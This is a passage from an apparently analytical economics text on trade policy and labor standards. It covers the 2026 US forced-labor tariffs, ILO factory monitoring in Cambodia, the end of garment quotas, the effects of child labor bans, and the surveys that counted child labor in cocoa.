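The United States has also tried to make other countries adopt bans. On 24 July 2026 it put tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban forced-labor goods or enforce a ban effectively. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the U.S. Trade Representative penalize unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. Officials told CBS News that countries without enforced bans have an "unfair advantage" (*Trump administration imposes new tariffs on dozens of countries*). For example, a shirtmaker there can buy cheap forced-labor cotton that an American competitor can't legally import.

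In June, USTR had found that 54 of the 60 economies had no ban and that six had one but didn't enforce it effectively, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *USTR Imposes Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Goods of 60 Economies* (2026). The table gives the final tariff rates, from USTR (2026) and Kelley Drye (2026).

| Tariff | Economies | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent on top of the normal tariff | 17, including Bangladesh, Canada, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom | They have a ban, have promised one in a trade agreement, or keep out some forced-labor goods |
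| Enough to bring the total to 10 percent | The EU and Taiwan | Special terms in line with their trade deals |
| Enough to bring the total to 12.5 percent | Japan, South Korea and Switzerland | Special terms in line with their trade deals |
| 12.5 percent on top of the normal tariff | 38, including China, Norway, Thailand and Vietnam | All others investigated |

The special terms matter a lot for clothing, where normal tariffs are high. If the normal tariff on a shirt is 16 percent, importers pay nothing extra on a European shirt but 26 percent in total on a Bangladeshi one. USTR plans to let Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia send limited amounts of clothing and textiles without the new tariff, depending on how much American cotton and other material they buy. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, says the stated aim is to replace materials that forced laborers probably made. The plan would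 also help American cotton growers.

The tariffs quickly changed other countries' laws. By Kelley Drye's count, only the United States, Canada and Mexico had bans in effect when the investigations began in March. By late July, 13 countries did. Six of the new ones, including Cambodia, India and Sri Lanka, acted during the investigations and had their proposed tariff rate cut from 12.5 to 10 percent. Vietnam announced its ban on 22 July, apparently too late for the lower rate. Colombia followed in September. Murphy, who advised the Biden administration, said in the Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times that advocates were seeing "sudden movement" in places where they had argued for action for a decade.

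Passing a forced-labor import ban moves a country from the higher tariff rate to the lower one, which saves 12.5 cents on a $5.00 shirt. Training inspectors and stopping shipments saves nothing more, because the country's goods still face a 10 percent tariff. Kelley Drye asks whether USTR will eventually go below 10 percent for countries that actually detain goods. Until it does, a government can get the full reduction just by passing a law. Canada passed its law years before it had blocked more than a handful of shipments.

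### The replacement for an expiring tariff

Critics say the forced-labor tariffs had little to do with forced labor. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump couldn't use an emergency law to put tariffs on nearly every country. He replaced those tariffs with a general 10 percent tariff under a law that limits such measures to 150 days. In May the Court of International Trade ruled that this tariff was also unlawful, though an appeals court suspended the ruling, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026). The forced-labor tariffs began at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, the minute the 10 percent tariff expired.

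Importers sued the same day. FreightWaves' *Importers sue over forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* reports that the spice company Burlap & Barrel alleged that USTR had chosen rates to match the old tariffs and then gathered findings to justify them. USTR finished all 60 investigations in 133 days, whereas it had spent more than seven months on a single investigation of China in 2017 and 2018. Burlap & Barrel says it buys only from suppliers that meet labor standards, but it still pays the tariff.

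The choice of countries supports the critics. USTR picked the largest trading partners, which supply 99.4 percent of American imports. Norwegian goods therefore face the higher rate, while Myanmar, whose army forces civilians to carry its supplies, isn't on the list. A program aimed at the worst abuses would hardly have chosen countries this way, but one meant to spread import bans might have, since a ban in a large economy closes a larger market. Even if the administration mainly wanted its tariffs back, one effect is that India and Colombia now have laws they lacked a year earlier.

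Four small businesses and 25 states run by Democrats argued their case before the Court of International Trade on 30 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs* (2026). Their lawyers said that USTR had to justify each country's tariff separately. The government replied that it had studied the problem thoroughly and didn't need to prove a burden on American commerce "with metaphysical certainty". The judges asked the businesses' lawyer whether he merely wanted "more paper", and asked the government whether it had ignored the statute's specific rules on forced labor.

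That second question could pose the greater risk to the government's case. Under the statute, a practice is unreasonable if it is a "persistent pattern of conduct that permits any form of forced or compulsory labor", according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Investigations, IEEPA Tariff Refund Developments And Legal Challenges* (2026). USTR objects that countries admit goods made with forced labor elsewhere, which a country can do without permitting forced labor at home. The government relies instead on the statute's broader language about unreasonable practices. The court could cancel the tariffs, or leave them in place and ask USTR for better reasons. It had not ruled by 3 December, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026).

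By then USTR had proposed the further tariffs over excess factory capacity, which could remove much of the reward for passing a ban. Steptoe notes that USTR would subtract the forced-labor tariff from the new one and set a single combined rate for each country. If that rate were 15 percent, goods from a country without a ban would face 12.5 percent over forced labor and 2.5 percent over capacity, while goods from a country with a ban would face 10 percent and 5 percent. The tariff on a $5.00 shirt would be 75 cents in either case.

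## Garment quotas in Cambodia and their worldwide end in 2005

In 1999 the United States told Cambodia that if its garment factories treated their workers better, the country could sell more clothing to Americans the following year. This was more demanding than the American terms in 2026, when a government could earn a lower tariff by passing a ban on forced-labor goods, even if it hardly enforced the ban. The 1999 offer was valuable because the United States then limited how much clothing it bought from developing countries. Those limits ended in 2005, and Cambodia had to compete with China without them.

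### Why a quota was worth money

The quotas came from the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which began in 1974. Under it, the United States, Canada and European countries set yearly limits on how much yarn, fabric and clothing each developing country could sell them. In 1995 WTO members began to phase the quotas out over ten years, and the last ones ended on 1 January 2005, as MacDonald (2006) explains in *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement*.

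Suppose a Chinese factory can make and ship a shirt for $3.10, but quotas keep shirts so scarce that American stores pay $5.00. Permission to export one more shirt is worth $1.90. A Cambodian factory that needs $4.50 to make the same shirt would lose to the Chinese one in an open market. But once China has used up its quota, the Cambodian factory can sell the shirt for $5.00 and earn a profit of 50 cents.

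Quotas therefore spread the garment industry to countries that might not otherwise have exported. Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, describes how Cambodia, which faced no quotas at first because it was new to the trade, attracted factory investors from Taiwan, China and South Korea. American and European buyers followed, partly to get around the limits on other countries. Cambodia's clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. That year American textile and clothing producers asked their government to limit imports from Cambodia, and American labor groups asked it to investigate abuses in the factories. The 1999 agreement addressed both requests.

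### The bonus and the inspectors

The United States and Cambodia signed the agreement on 20 January 1999 (Kolben 2004, *Trade, Monitoring, and the ILO*). It set quotas on the twelve largest categories of Cambodian clothing for three years. If Cambodia achieved "substantial compliance" with its own labor law and international labor rights, the United States would raise the quotas for the following year. Officials met twice a year to agree on goals they could reach within months, such as issuing a missing regulation or ending a serious abuse at a particular factory.

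The governments needed reliable information about conditions in the factories. Cambodian civil servants earned an average of $28 a month, while the minimum wage for garment workers was $45, and labor inspectors often took bribes. Private auditing firms weren't credible enough for a decision that affected a whole industry. The governments turned to the ILO, which had supervised governments for eighty years but had never inspected a factory. The ILO agreed to the project in May 2000, trained eight Cambodian monitors and gave them a checklist of 156 items. The first three years cost $1.4 million, or $2.33 a year per worker.

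The United States raised the quotas by 9 percent for each year from 2000 to 2002, 12 percent for 2003 and 18 percent for 2004. It decided on the first two increases before the ILO had reported anything. The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia* describes one of the 9 percent increases as a reward for progress that still fell short of international standards. Van Sou Ieng, the head of the manufacturers' association, complained that the increase was too small for the effort the factories had made.

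Unlike a trade preference, the bonus came only after Cambodia had improved, and Cambodia had to earn it again every year. The United States could also refuse the bonus without disrupting existing trade, whereas withdrawing a preference would disrupt it.

### How one factory's record affected the rest

The original design was flawed because the bonus went to the country as a whole, but each factory could choose whether to let the ILO in. Suppose 200 factories share a bonus worth $50 million in extra sales, or $250,000 each. A factory that spends $20,000 on better conditions gets the same share as one that spends nothing. Each owner would like the others to make the improvements, just as each country in the shirt example would like the other to pay for safe buildings.

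The Cambodian government corrected this in March 2001 by reserving the American quota for factories that accepted monitoring. Every factory then joined. But the rule only required factories to admit inspectors, so owners could still ignore what they found.

Publicity gave owners a reason to act on the findings. After its first visits, the ILO published combined results for a group of factories without naming them. It gave them several months to correct the problems, inspected them again, and then published each factory's name with a list of what it had and hadn't fixed. Buyers could move their orders away from a bad factory, and other owners had a reason to press it to improve because its violations put their own bonus at risk.

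The ILO's reports also protected good factories. Nike had left Cambodia after a BBC program interviewed two workers who seemed to be underage at one of its suppliers. It came back after the first report found little child labor. Nike had its own inspectors, but the public would hardly have believed them over the BBC.

### What the inspectors found on their return

Polaski tabulated the results for the first 121 factories that the ILO visited twice.

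| | Nothing to fix on the first visit | Fixed everything by the second visit | Fixed some problems | Fixed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Safety and health | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom of association | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Nearly every factory corrected something about pay. Hours were harder to change, perhaps because long shifts let a factory finish an urgent order without hiring more people. About 69 percent of the factories had carried out, or were carrying out, at least a third of the ILO's recommendations. No factory complied fully on safety. Polaski calls this progress remarkable, and it probably was by the standards of most factory inspections. But she isn't a neutral observer, since she had led the American delegation in some of the talks with Cambodia.

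The talks also changed Cambodian law. The government issued rules on how a union proves that it represents a factory's workers, and set up a council to arbitrate disputes. In its first ten months the council heard 28 cases and resolved 85 percent of the disputes.

Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, followed the factories through 1,154 inspections between 2001 and 2008. Factories met an average of 60 percent of the overtime requirements on the first visit and 76 percent on the fifth. Compliance on maternity benefits rose from 77 to 92 percent. Compliance on heat, noise and ventilation hardly changed, and forced labor was almost absent from the start. Some of the gain probably reflects which factories survived. Inspectors recorded no second visit to 37 of the first 119 factories, most likely because those factories had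 closed, and only 51 factories had reached a fifth visit.

### When the ILO stopped naming factories

In November 2006 the program, by then called Better Factories Cambodia, stopped publishing the names of factories that broke the rules but continued its inspections. The table shows the average share of requirements that factories met before and after the change.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
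|---|---|---|---|
| While the program named factories | 82.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| After it stopped | 88.3% | 88.4% | 89.2% |

Compliance was higher after the program stopped naming factories, because factories kept most of their earlier improvements and new factories started at a higher level. But it improved more slowly. Between the first and second visits, compliance rose by 2.3 points while the program named factories and by 0.1 points afterwards. Ang and colleagues estimate that naming made a factory about 25 percentage points more likely to meet a requirement for the first time.

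That estimate is probably too high. Naming ended for every factory at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and factories may have made the easy improvements first. Comparing factories by their main buyer gives better evidence. After November 2006, compliance kept rising slowly where that buyer published reports on its social responsibility, but fell where it didn't. Running out of easy improvements could explain a slowdown, but not why compliance fell in factories with less to fear from their buyers.

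Even those factories didn't return to their original conditions. Ang and colleagues suggest that managers had found that some improvements raised productivity or quality. A simpler explanation for part of this is that removing some existing improvements, such as a fire exit, would save no money.

The program began naming factories again in late 2013 and put the results online in March 2014. It now published each factory's compliance on 21 critical issues, including minimum wages, child labor and unlocked emergency exits. It also listed the factories with the worst overall records. In *Lights On*, Robertson (2019) found that compliance on the 21 issues improved compared with the program's other requirements. The program's own count of violations on those issues fell from 281 to 196.

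The comparison may overstate the benefit. If a factory moves its safety manager from unlisted problems to listed ones, compliance might rise by two points on the listed problems and fall by two on the unlisted ones. The estimated gain would then be four points, although conditions overall were no better. Average compliance across all requirements did fall between 2011 and 2017, and Robertson acknowledges that factories may have shifted their efforts in this way.

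Naming also failed with the worst factories, whose compliance fell further behind. Many were small, and Cambodian-owned factories were prominent among those that later closed. An owner struggling to stay in business may not have the money to improve, whatever is published about him online. Factories with poor records did much better if they supplied a buyer concerned about its reputation.

### What happened when the quotas ended

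The end of the quotas was a more severe test of displacement than any labor standard has been. *Testing the theory of trade policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2009) found that the American import price of Chinese goods previously under quota fell by 38 percent in 2005. Prices from other exporters fell less, and prices of goods that had not been under quota barely changed, so cheaper cotton or shipping is unlikely to have been the cause. The quotas had cost Americans about $63 per household a year.

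Thirty-eight percent of a $5.00 shirt's price is $1.90, nineteen times the 10 cents for a safe building. Chinese exports also shifted toward cheaper goods, because quotas had favored better shirts. If permission to export costs $2 per shirt, it raises the price of a $4 shirt by 50 percent but the price of a $10 shirt by only 20 percent.

Buyers responded to the lower prices. Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott found in *China's Experience Under the Multifiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* that quotas had restricted China more than other countries. In 2005 China's exports to the United States surged, while those of nearly all other regions fell. These figures show that production can move when the price difference is large enough, but not whether it would move for a difference of 2 percent.

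The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reported that Cambodia's garment exports and jobs continued to grow after the quotas expired, although Cambodians had expected severe losses. Shortly before the quotas ended, Lesley wrote in *Safeguarding the Cambodian dream* that the industry employed 280,000 people and helped support at least a million. Polaski, who worked at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a lower figure of 220,000 workers at the end of 2004, up from about 80,000 in 1998.

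One reason was that China's clothing exports didn't stay unrestricted for long. During 2005 the United States and the EU put new limits on some Chinese clothing, under a temporary safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the WTO. The European limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the American ones until the end of 2008. Buyers were also reluctant to depend on one country, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a 2005 conference, *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World*. Cambodia therefore didn't face full Chinese competition in the years when people most feared it.

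### Did buyers stay for the standards or the prices?

Cambodia's government and manufacturers hoped that good labor standards would keep buyers in the country after the quotas ended. In 2003 they asked the ILO to continue its inspections past that date, and they helped pay for them. In a World Bank survey that Polaski cites, buyers rated Cambodia's labor standards above those of its regional competitors and said they would keep buying there if the ILO stayed. Gap, the largest customer, announced that it would continue to buy. The inspections protected the buyers' reputations, and the buyers paid nothing for them.

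Buyers' orders are stronger evidence than their survey answers. According to Polaski, Cambodia's exports to the United States grew between 1999 and 2002 by 45 percent in the categories under quota and by 302 percent in the others. Better conditions earned no bonus in the other categories, so she concludes that the labor record itself attracted buyers. But quotas held back growth only in the first group, so the same gap could have appeared even if no buyer cared about conditions. She also overstates the rise in the share of these exports outside the quotas, which by her own dollar figures went from 16 to 35 percent, not from 19 to 53 percent.

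The bonus itself accounts for only a small part of the growth in jobs. Polaski estimates that it created about 13,000 jobs in 2002, while the industry added roughly 140,000 between 1998 and 2004.

The manufacturers doubted that labor standards would bring in money. Van Sou Ieng told The Cambodia Daily that buyers still insisted on lower prices, whatever they said about Cambodia's labor record. Bangladesh's experience supports his view, since it remained one of the largest clothing exporters with lower wages, unsafe buildings and no comparable program until Rana Plaza collapsed.

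Individual factories provide some evidence for the other side. Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2013), in *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?*, found that Cambodian factories that improved their compliance were more likely to survive. They rejected the possibility that the type of buyer or access to credit explained both compliance and survival. Capable management might still explain why a factory both obeys the law and stays open. The study also compared factories within Cambodia, so it can't explain why buyers chose Cambodia over Vietnam.

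The industry probably owed its survival more to low wages, limits on Chinese exports, and duty-free access to the EU, part of which Cambodia lost in 2020, than to better labor standards. Better standards may have swayed some buyers who worried about their reputations. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that several years of inspections and rising compliance didn't drive the industry out of Cambodia.

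### Better Work and its results

In 2007 the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, started Better Work, a similar program for other countries. It has since operated in 12 countries, combining inspections with advice and training. It has also published factories' names in some of those countries, including Jordan and Vietnam. It can't offer the Cambodian quota bonus, because the quotas no longer exist.

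Better Work commissioned an evaluation from Tufts University, *The Impact of Better Work* by Brown, Dehejia and colleagues (2016), which used nearly 15,000 survey responses from workers and 2,000 from managers in Haiti, Indonesia, Jordan, Nicaragua and Vietnam. According to UN News' *UN-backed programme found to improve working conditions in global garment factories* (2016), workers' take-home pay rose and they worried less about low wages and excessive overtime. Better Work also reports that member factories become more profitable. *Understanding impact*, its review of research from 2017 to 2022, attributes this to larger exports and higher prices.

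A field experiment in Cambodia found less benefit for the factories. *Is Social Compliance Win-Win for Workers and Firms?* (Antolin, Babbitt and colleagues, 2020) studied 57 factories that had recently joined the program. The researchers randomly scheduled each factory's next inspection for 11 or 15 months after the last one, and also randomized when they surveyed the workers, so on a given date some factories had just been inspected and similar ones were still waiting.

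Working time fell by 5.8 hours a week after a factory's first inspection, from an average of 64, and then rose by about 20 minutes a month. This result is based on few factories, since only 12 of the 57 had never been inspected when the study began. The researchers found no statistically significant change in weekly pay, so workers appear to have earned about as much in less time.

Antolin and colleagues estimate that hourly pay rose 41 percent, which is hard to reconcile with steady weekly pay. Cutting the work week from 64 hours to 58 for the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by about 10 percent. The rest of the 41 percent comes from an estimated $18 increase in weekly pay, which could easily be due to chance.

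The difference matters for whether good conditions pay for themselves. Productivity rose by an estimated 26 to 31 percent. Because that is less than 41 percent, Antolin and colleagues conclude that labor took a larger share of costs and that the effect on profits is unclear. If hourly pay rose by only 10 percent, factories may have gained a good deal. Antolin and colleagues also cite mixed research on whether buyers reward better conditions. Some studies found that they do, but another found that orders were more likely to grow at factories where standards were declining.

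Before the study, 75 percent of the factories' managers said that more comfortable conditions went with higher productivity. But only 10 percent thought that paying workers what they had been promised increased profits, and 18 percent thought it reduced them.

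## Child labor bans, boycotts and the cocoa surveys

Nike left Cambodia because two workers seemed to be underage. Most governments forbid at least some child labor, and few brands will tolerate it once the public knows. Yet UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* shows how much remains. A child who loses a factory job may go to school or find other work, so child labor can disappear from export factories without becoming less common overall.

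### When a ban can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) assume that parents send their children to work because the family can't live on what the adults earn. As evidence, they point out that children from families that aren't poor seldom work, even in very poor countries. They also assume that adults can do the work children do.

Suppose a country has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. Parents send their child to work only if the adult earns less than $60 a month. Employers pay adults $70 when only adults work. If the children work too, labor is more plentiful, so an adult earns $45 and a child $22.50. Either situation can last, because no family needs its child's pay when adults earn $70, but every family needs it when they earn $45. The children's work is itself part of the reason adults earn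 so little in the second case.

A complete ban would move this country from the second situation to the first. Each family would gain $2.50, and the government could later repeal the ban without sending any child back to work. The table compares this country with a poorer one, where employers have less use for extra labor at any wage above $50.

| | Adult wage | Child's wage | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|
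| First country, children work | $45.00 | $22.50 | $67.50 |
| First country, complete ban | $70.00 | – | $70.00 |
| Poorer country, children work | $42.50 | $21.25 | $63.75 |
| Poorer country, complete ban | $50.00 | – | $50.00 |

In the poorer country, the ban costs each family $13.75. Adults still earn less than $60, so parents would send their children back to work as soon as they could. Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have been like the poorer country in the early nineteenth century and like the first country by mid-century. In 1851, 37 percent of English and Welsh boys aged 10 to 14 worked, despite two major laws restricting child labor in factories.

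### Partial and weakly enforced bans

Few bans cover every employer. An import ban on goods made by children affects only export industries, and governments can hardly inspect family farms. If a ban in the first country covered less than two-thirds of employers, adults would fill the jobs at those employers and the children would work for the others, so nobody's pay would change. If it covered 70 percent, the children would crowd into the remaining employers and their pay would fall to $18.33. Adults would earn $48.57, still below $60, so every child would keep working and each family would lose 60 cents a month.

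A ban that covers everyone but is weakly enforced can also make things worse by sending more children to work, as Kaushik Basu showed in 2005. Suppose a family needs $20 a month on top of what the adults earn, and one of its two children earns exactly that. After the ban, an employer expects to pay a $200 fine for one child in fifty each month. That adds $4 to the monthly cost of employing a child, so the employer cuts the child's pay to $16. The family is now $4 short and sends the second child to work.

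The effect of a ban that covers only factories depends on how easily workers can change jobs. If adults can move freely between factories and farms, they replace the children in the factories while the children move to the farms, and child labor stays the same overall. If adults can't easily get factory jobs, wages fall and more children may work in either place.

### India's 1986 law

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, tested these predictions in India. A 1986 law banned employers from hiring children under 14 in certain industries, including matches, construction and clothing. It exempted most farm work and all family businesses, and only about a tenth of working children had jobs in the banned occupations. Enforcement was weak. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors recorded about 163,000 violations, which led to roughly 8,700 convictions.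 Employers could also buy fake age certificates for 100 rupees.

The researchers used national surveys from 1983, before the law, and from 1987–88 and 1993–94. They first compared children aged 10 to 13, whom the law covered, with those aged 14 to 17. The share of children who worked fell in both groups, but it fell by 2.6 percentage points less among the younger children.

This difference-in-differences estimate is open to doubt. India was changing quickly, and work may have been declining faster among teenagers for reasons unrelated to the law. Younger children also worked less to begin with, so their rate had less room to fall. Bharadwaj and colleagues had only one survey from before the law, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had been on the same trend. When they compared only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, the effect was much smaller and they couldn't distinguish it from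 zero.

Their main test therefore compares children of the same age. If the law cut the pay of a 12-year-old, her siblings might have to work to make up for it. A ten-year-old with a 12-year-old sister should then be more likely to start work than a ten-year-old whose sister is 15. Among children aged 10 to 13, having a sibling in the affected age range raised the chance of working by 0.9 percentage points after the law, or about 8 percent of the earlier rate. Among those aged 6 to 9, the increase was 0.4 percentage points, or 25 percent of a very low earlier rate.

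Several other results support their explanation. Children's wages fell by 7.8 percent relative to adults' wages. They found the sibling effect only in states where inspections were more likely. When they pretended that the law had begun between the two later surveys, the effect disappeared.

Only about 4 percent of the main sample reported a wage, and the inspection figures date from 1997 to 2005. Most of the additional work by siblings was on family farms and in family businesses, which may pay no wage. The study gives good evidence that the law failed to reduce child labor, and somewhat weaker evidence that it caused a small increase. Families owned slightly less and ate a slightly higher share of cheap staple foods, so they didn't become better off.

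### Bans with better results

Studies in Latin America found that bans can reduce child labor. Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (2022) found no effect on Brazilian children as a whole, but paid work by urban boys fell by 35 percent and more of them attended school without working. Mexico raised its minimum age from 14 to 15 in 2015 and introduced penalties. *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2022) estimates that these changes lowered the probability of a child working by 1.2 percentage points and raised school enrollment by 2.2 points.

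In 2014 Bolivia did nearly the opposite, lowering the working age from 14 to as young as 10 but giving working children legal protections and benefits. Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio found in *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers* that work by children under 14 decreased, especially where inspections were more likely. Employers apparently hired fewer children once they had to treat them better.

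In both India and Bolivia, the law made it more expensive to employ children. Families may have responded differently because those in India in the 1980s were poorer and needed the money more. Basu's model predicts an increase in child labor only if families have to replace the lost pay, so the prediction shouldn't apply to a child who works for spending money.

### How a boycott can weaken support for a ban

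In *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2010) consider who in a poor country would campaign for a child labor ban. Adult workers with little education compete with children for jobs, so they have a reason to support one. But those with large, poor families also need their own children's income. Whether a country adopts a ban depends partly on which interest is stronger.

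A foreign boycott can weaken domestic support for a ban on child labor. Suppose foreign buyers refuse shirts from factories that employ children, and the children move to farms and workshops that supply the home market. The adults who sew shirts no longer compete with children, so their union, which might have led a campaign for a national ban, has less to gain from one. The boycott may therefore leave more children at work in the long run, even though it removes them from making the goods that foreigners buy.

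This is a theoretical argument about politics, and one country's experience couldn't prove it. The history of the match ban fits part of it, since British manufacturers supported a ban when it also removed their competitors. But foreign pressure can also provide money for schools or embarrass a government into acting, and the theory gives less weight to these effects. If the theory is right, child-labor clauses in trade agreements will work better when they cover the whole country rather than only exports.

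### The dismissals in Bangladesh

Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa first introduced his Child Labor Deterrence Act, which would have banned imports of goods made by children, in 1992. Congress never passed it, but factory owners in Bangladesh, which sold most of its clothing to the United States, began to dismiss children before any law could take effect.

Writers commonly say that 50,000 children lost their jobs. Shahidul News, the website of the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam, traces the number to an October 1994 press release from the garment employers, who opposed the bill and so had a reason to emphasize the harm it did. An employee of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told the site's writer that the jobs "went overnight", which supports the claim that children were dismissed but not the exact number. A text republished in Apparel Search's *Child Labor in Apparel Sector* says only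 that factories dismissed "thousands" who had no safety net. The date is also uncertain. In a 1999 Mother Jones article, the journalist Sarah Bachman put the dismissals in 1992.

The evidence on where the children went is weaker still. Bachman wrote that UNICEF researchers found them in other, often more dangerous jobs, including prostitution. Basu and Van give a similar account of children breaking bricks in the sun, but it isn't independent, because their only source is a 1995 newspaper commentary by Bachman. Researchers can establish that some children ended up in worse jobs by visiting former workers. To find out what share did, they would have needed a list of the dismissed children and a way to trace most of them, including those who went back to their villages or started school.

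Still, the basic story is plausible. The families needed the money, and the factories dismissed the children before anyone had arranged an alternative. Zwolinski's argument about sweatshop jobs is more persuasive here than for most safety rules, because the threatened bill eliminated the jobs themselves. It is less persuasive as a defense of letting children choose, since a ten-year-old can't judge the risks of a job as an adult can.

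### Schools first

In July 1995 the garment manufacturers' association signed an agreement with the ILO and UNICEF to end child labor in its factories. Employers were to stop dismissing children until school places were ready. According to New Tactics, a site that collects human rights methods, the program covered 2,500 factories and gave former child workers three years of informal schooling to prepare them for ordinary schools. Their families also received a small monthly payment, and ILO monitors visited the factories. In May 1996 the U.S. government gave the ILO $867,000 for this work (U.S. Department of Labor, *Labor Department Funds Grant On Eradication of Child Labor*, 1996), which is less than $350 per factory.

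The agreement reversed the order of events by requiring that a child have a school place before losing a job. The payment replaced part of the lost wages, and in Basu's model it is the loss of those wages that drives siblings to work. But the agreement came after most of the dismissals, and children who had already left the factories were hard to find. It also applied only to the exporters' association, so a child could still work in a shop that sewed for the home market. The three parties signed a second agreement in June 2000. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* lists among the later work a pilot system for tracking what happened to the former child workers. Finding out whether the first dismissals had done harm would have required such a system in 1993.

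Exporters of soccer balls in Sialkot, Pakistan, made a similar agreement with the ILO and UNICEF in Atlanta in February 1997. Children and their parents there sewed the panels together by hand at home for subcontractors. Because inspectors could not visit thousands of houses, the exporters who joined agreed to move the stitching over 18 months into registered centers, where monitors could check who was doing it. Aid groups offered the families schooling and small loans.

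Moving stitching from homes to centers made child labor much easier to detect, but some adults lost their jobs. Many women in the area couldn't work outside the home, because of custom or because they had children to look after. Some exporters later opened centers for women only. The monitors could report that no children were stitching in the centers, but not whether the children who used to stitch were in school or had moved to brick kilns or other local workshops.

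The centers did not end home stitching for good either. In November 2006 Nike stopped buying from Saga Sports, its main supplier in Sialkot, after finding that the company had sent balls out to be sewn in homes. An owner with an urgent order still had a reason to use cheap labor that monitors couldn't see. Both programs show that exporters can remove most children from one stage of production when a few large buyers insist. Bangladesh already had factories where inspectors could look for children, and Sialkot had to create workplaces they could visit, but cocoa grows on more than a million small farms, which are harder to inspect.

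### The cocoa protocol and its deadlines

Most of the world's cocoa comes from Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. In June 2001, after news reports of child slavery on farms there, the US House of Representatives passed an amendment by Representative Eliot Engel of New York to fund a label for chocolate made without slave labor. Chocolate companies feared that they couldn't honestly use such a label and lobbied against it. Before the Senate passed any such measure, they negotiated a voluntary alternative with Engel and Senator Tom Harkin, and signed it that September.

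The Harkin–Engel Protocol committed the industry to ending the worst forms of child labor in cocoa. Under a 1999 ILO convention, these include slavery and hazardous work. The industry was to develop a public certification system by July 2005, but the protocol set no penalty for missing the deadline.

| Deadline | What the industry or its partners had promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Standards for certifying cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labor | Missed; the parties set a new date |
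| July 2008 | A certification system covering half the growing areas in the two countries | Not fully in place; the parties extended the date again |
| End of 2010 | A complete system with independent checks | Replaced that September by a new plan |
| 2020 | A 70 percent cut in the worst forms of child labor | Missed |

The promises changed along with the dates. At first, certification suggested a statement about the cocoa itself, which shoppers might use to choose between chocolate bars. By 2008 it meant collecting and publishing information about whole growing regions. The 2010 plan set a target for the number of child laborers, and the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana shared responsibility for it. This was a better goal because it concerned the children rather than the paperwork, but it also made it harder to tell which company had failed.

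### How the surveys counted children

The US Labor Department paid researchers at Tulane University to measure progress through surveys in the 2008/09 and 2013/14 harvest seasons. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, did the third survey in 2018/19. Its staff interviewed 5,552 children and 2,809 heads of household, according to a summary republished by PAEPARD (2020), an African and European farm research partnership.

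Not all work counts as child labor. A teenager who helps on the family farm for a few hours after school may be within the rules. The researchers counted children who worked too many hours for their age or did at least one hazardous task, such as using a machete, carrying heavy loads or handling pesticides. If a training program stops a boy from spraying pesticide but he still carries heavy sacks, he is safer, but the total doesn't change. Mosley's index of union rights has the same weakness.

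Tulane estimated that 2.12 million children were in child labor in cocoa in 2013/14 (White 2015, *Tulane releases report on child labour in cocoa production*). For 2018/19, NORC estimated 1.56 million, split almost evenly between Ghana and Ivory Coast. About 95 percent of those children did hazardous work. Child labor appeared to have fallen by about a quarter, and the trade publication Confectionery Production reported a decrease in *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production*.

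In farming households in the cocoa regions, the share of children in cocoa-related child labor rose from 31 percent in 2008/09 to 45 percent in 2018/19, according to NORC figures cited by Kakaoplattform, a Swiss association for sustainable cocoa. If the 70 percent cut had applied to this measure, the share would have fallen to about 9 percent.

### Which comparisons are valid

The two totals are not comparable. A survey can't interview everyone, so each child in it stands for many others. If researchers find 5,000 child laborers and each stands for 400 children, their estimate is 2 million. If each should have stood for only 300, the correct total is 1.5 million, and the estimate falls by half a million even though no child has stopped working. The International Cocoa Initiative's *Technical summary of 2018/9 NORC Survey* explains that an independent review found errors of this kind in the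 earlier totals. NORC (2020) ruled out comparing its total with the earlier ones. The percentages are safer to compare, because an error that inflates the numbers of child laborers and of all children by the same factor cancels out.

Defenders of the industry can still object that the increase from 31 to 45 percent could reflect the spread of cocoa farming, since cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62 percent over the ten years. Suppose that 62 of every 100 children in farming households lived on cocoa farms at the start and half of those did child labor, making the share 31 percent. If farmers elsewhere then took up cocoa until 90 of the 100 children lived on cocoa farms, the share would reach 45 percent even though each cocoa farm was as likely as before to use child labor.

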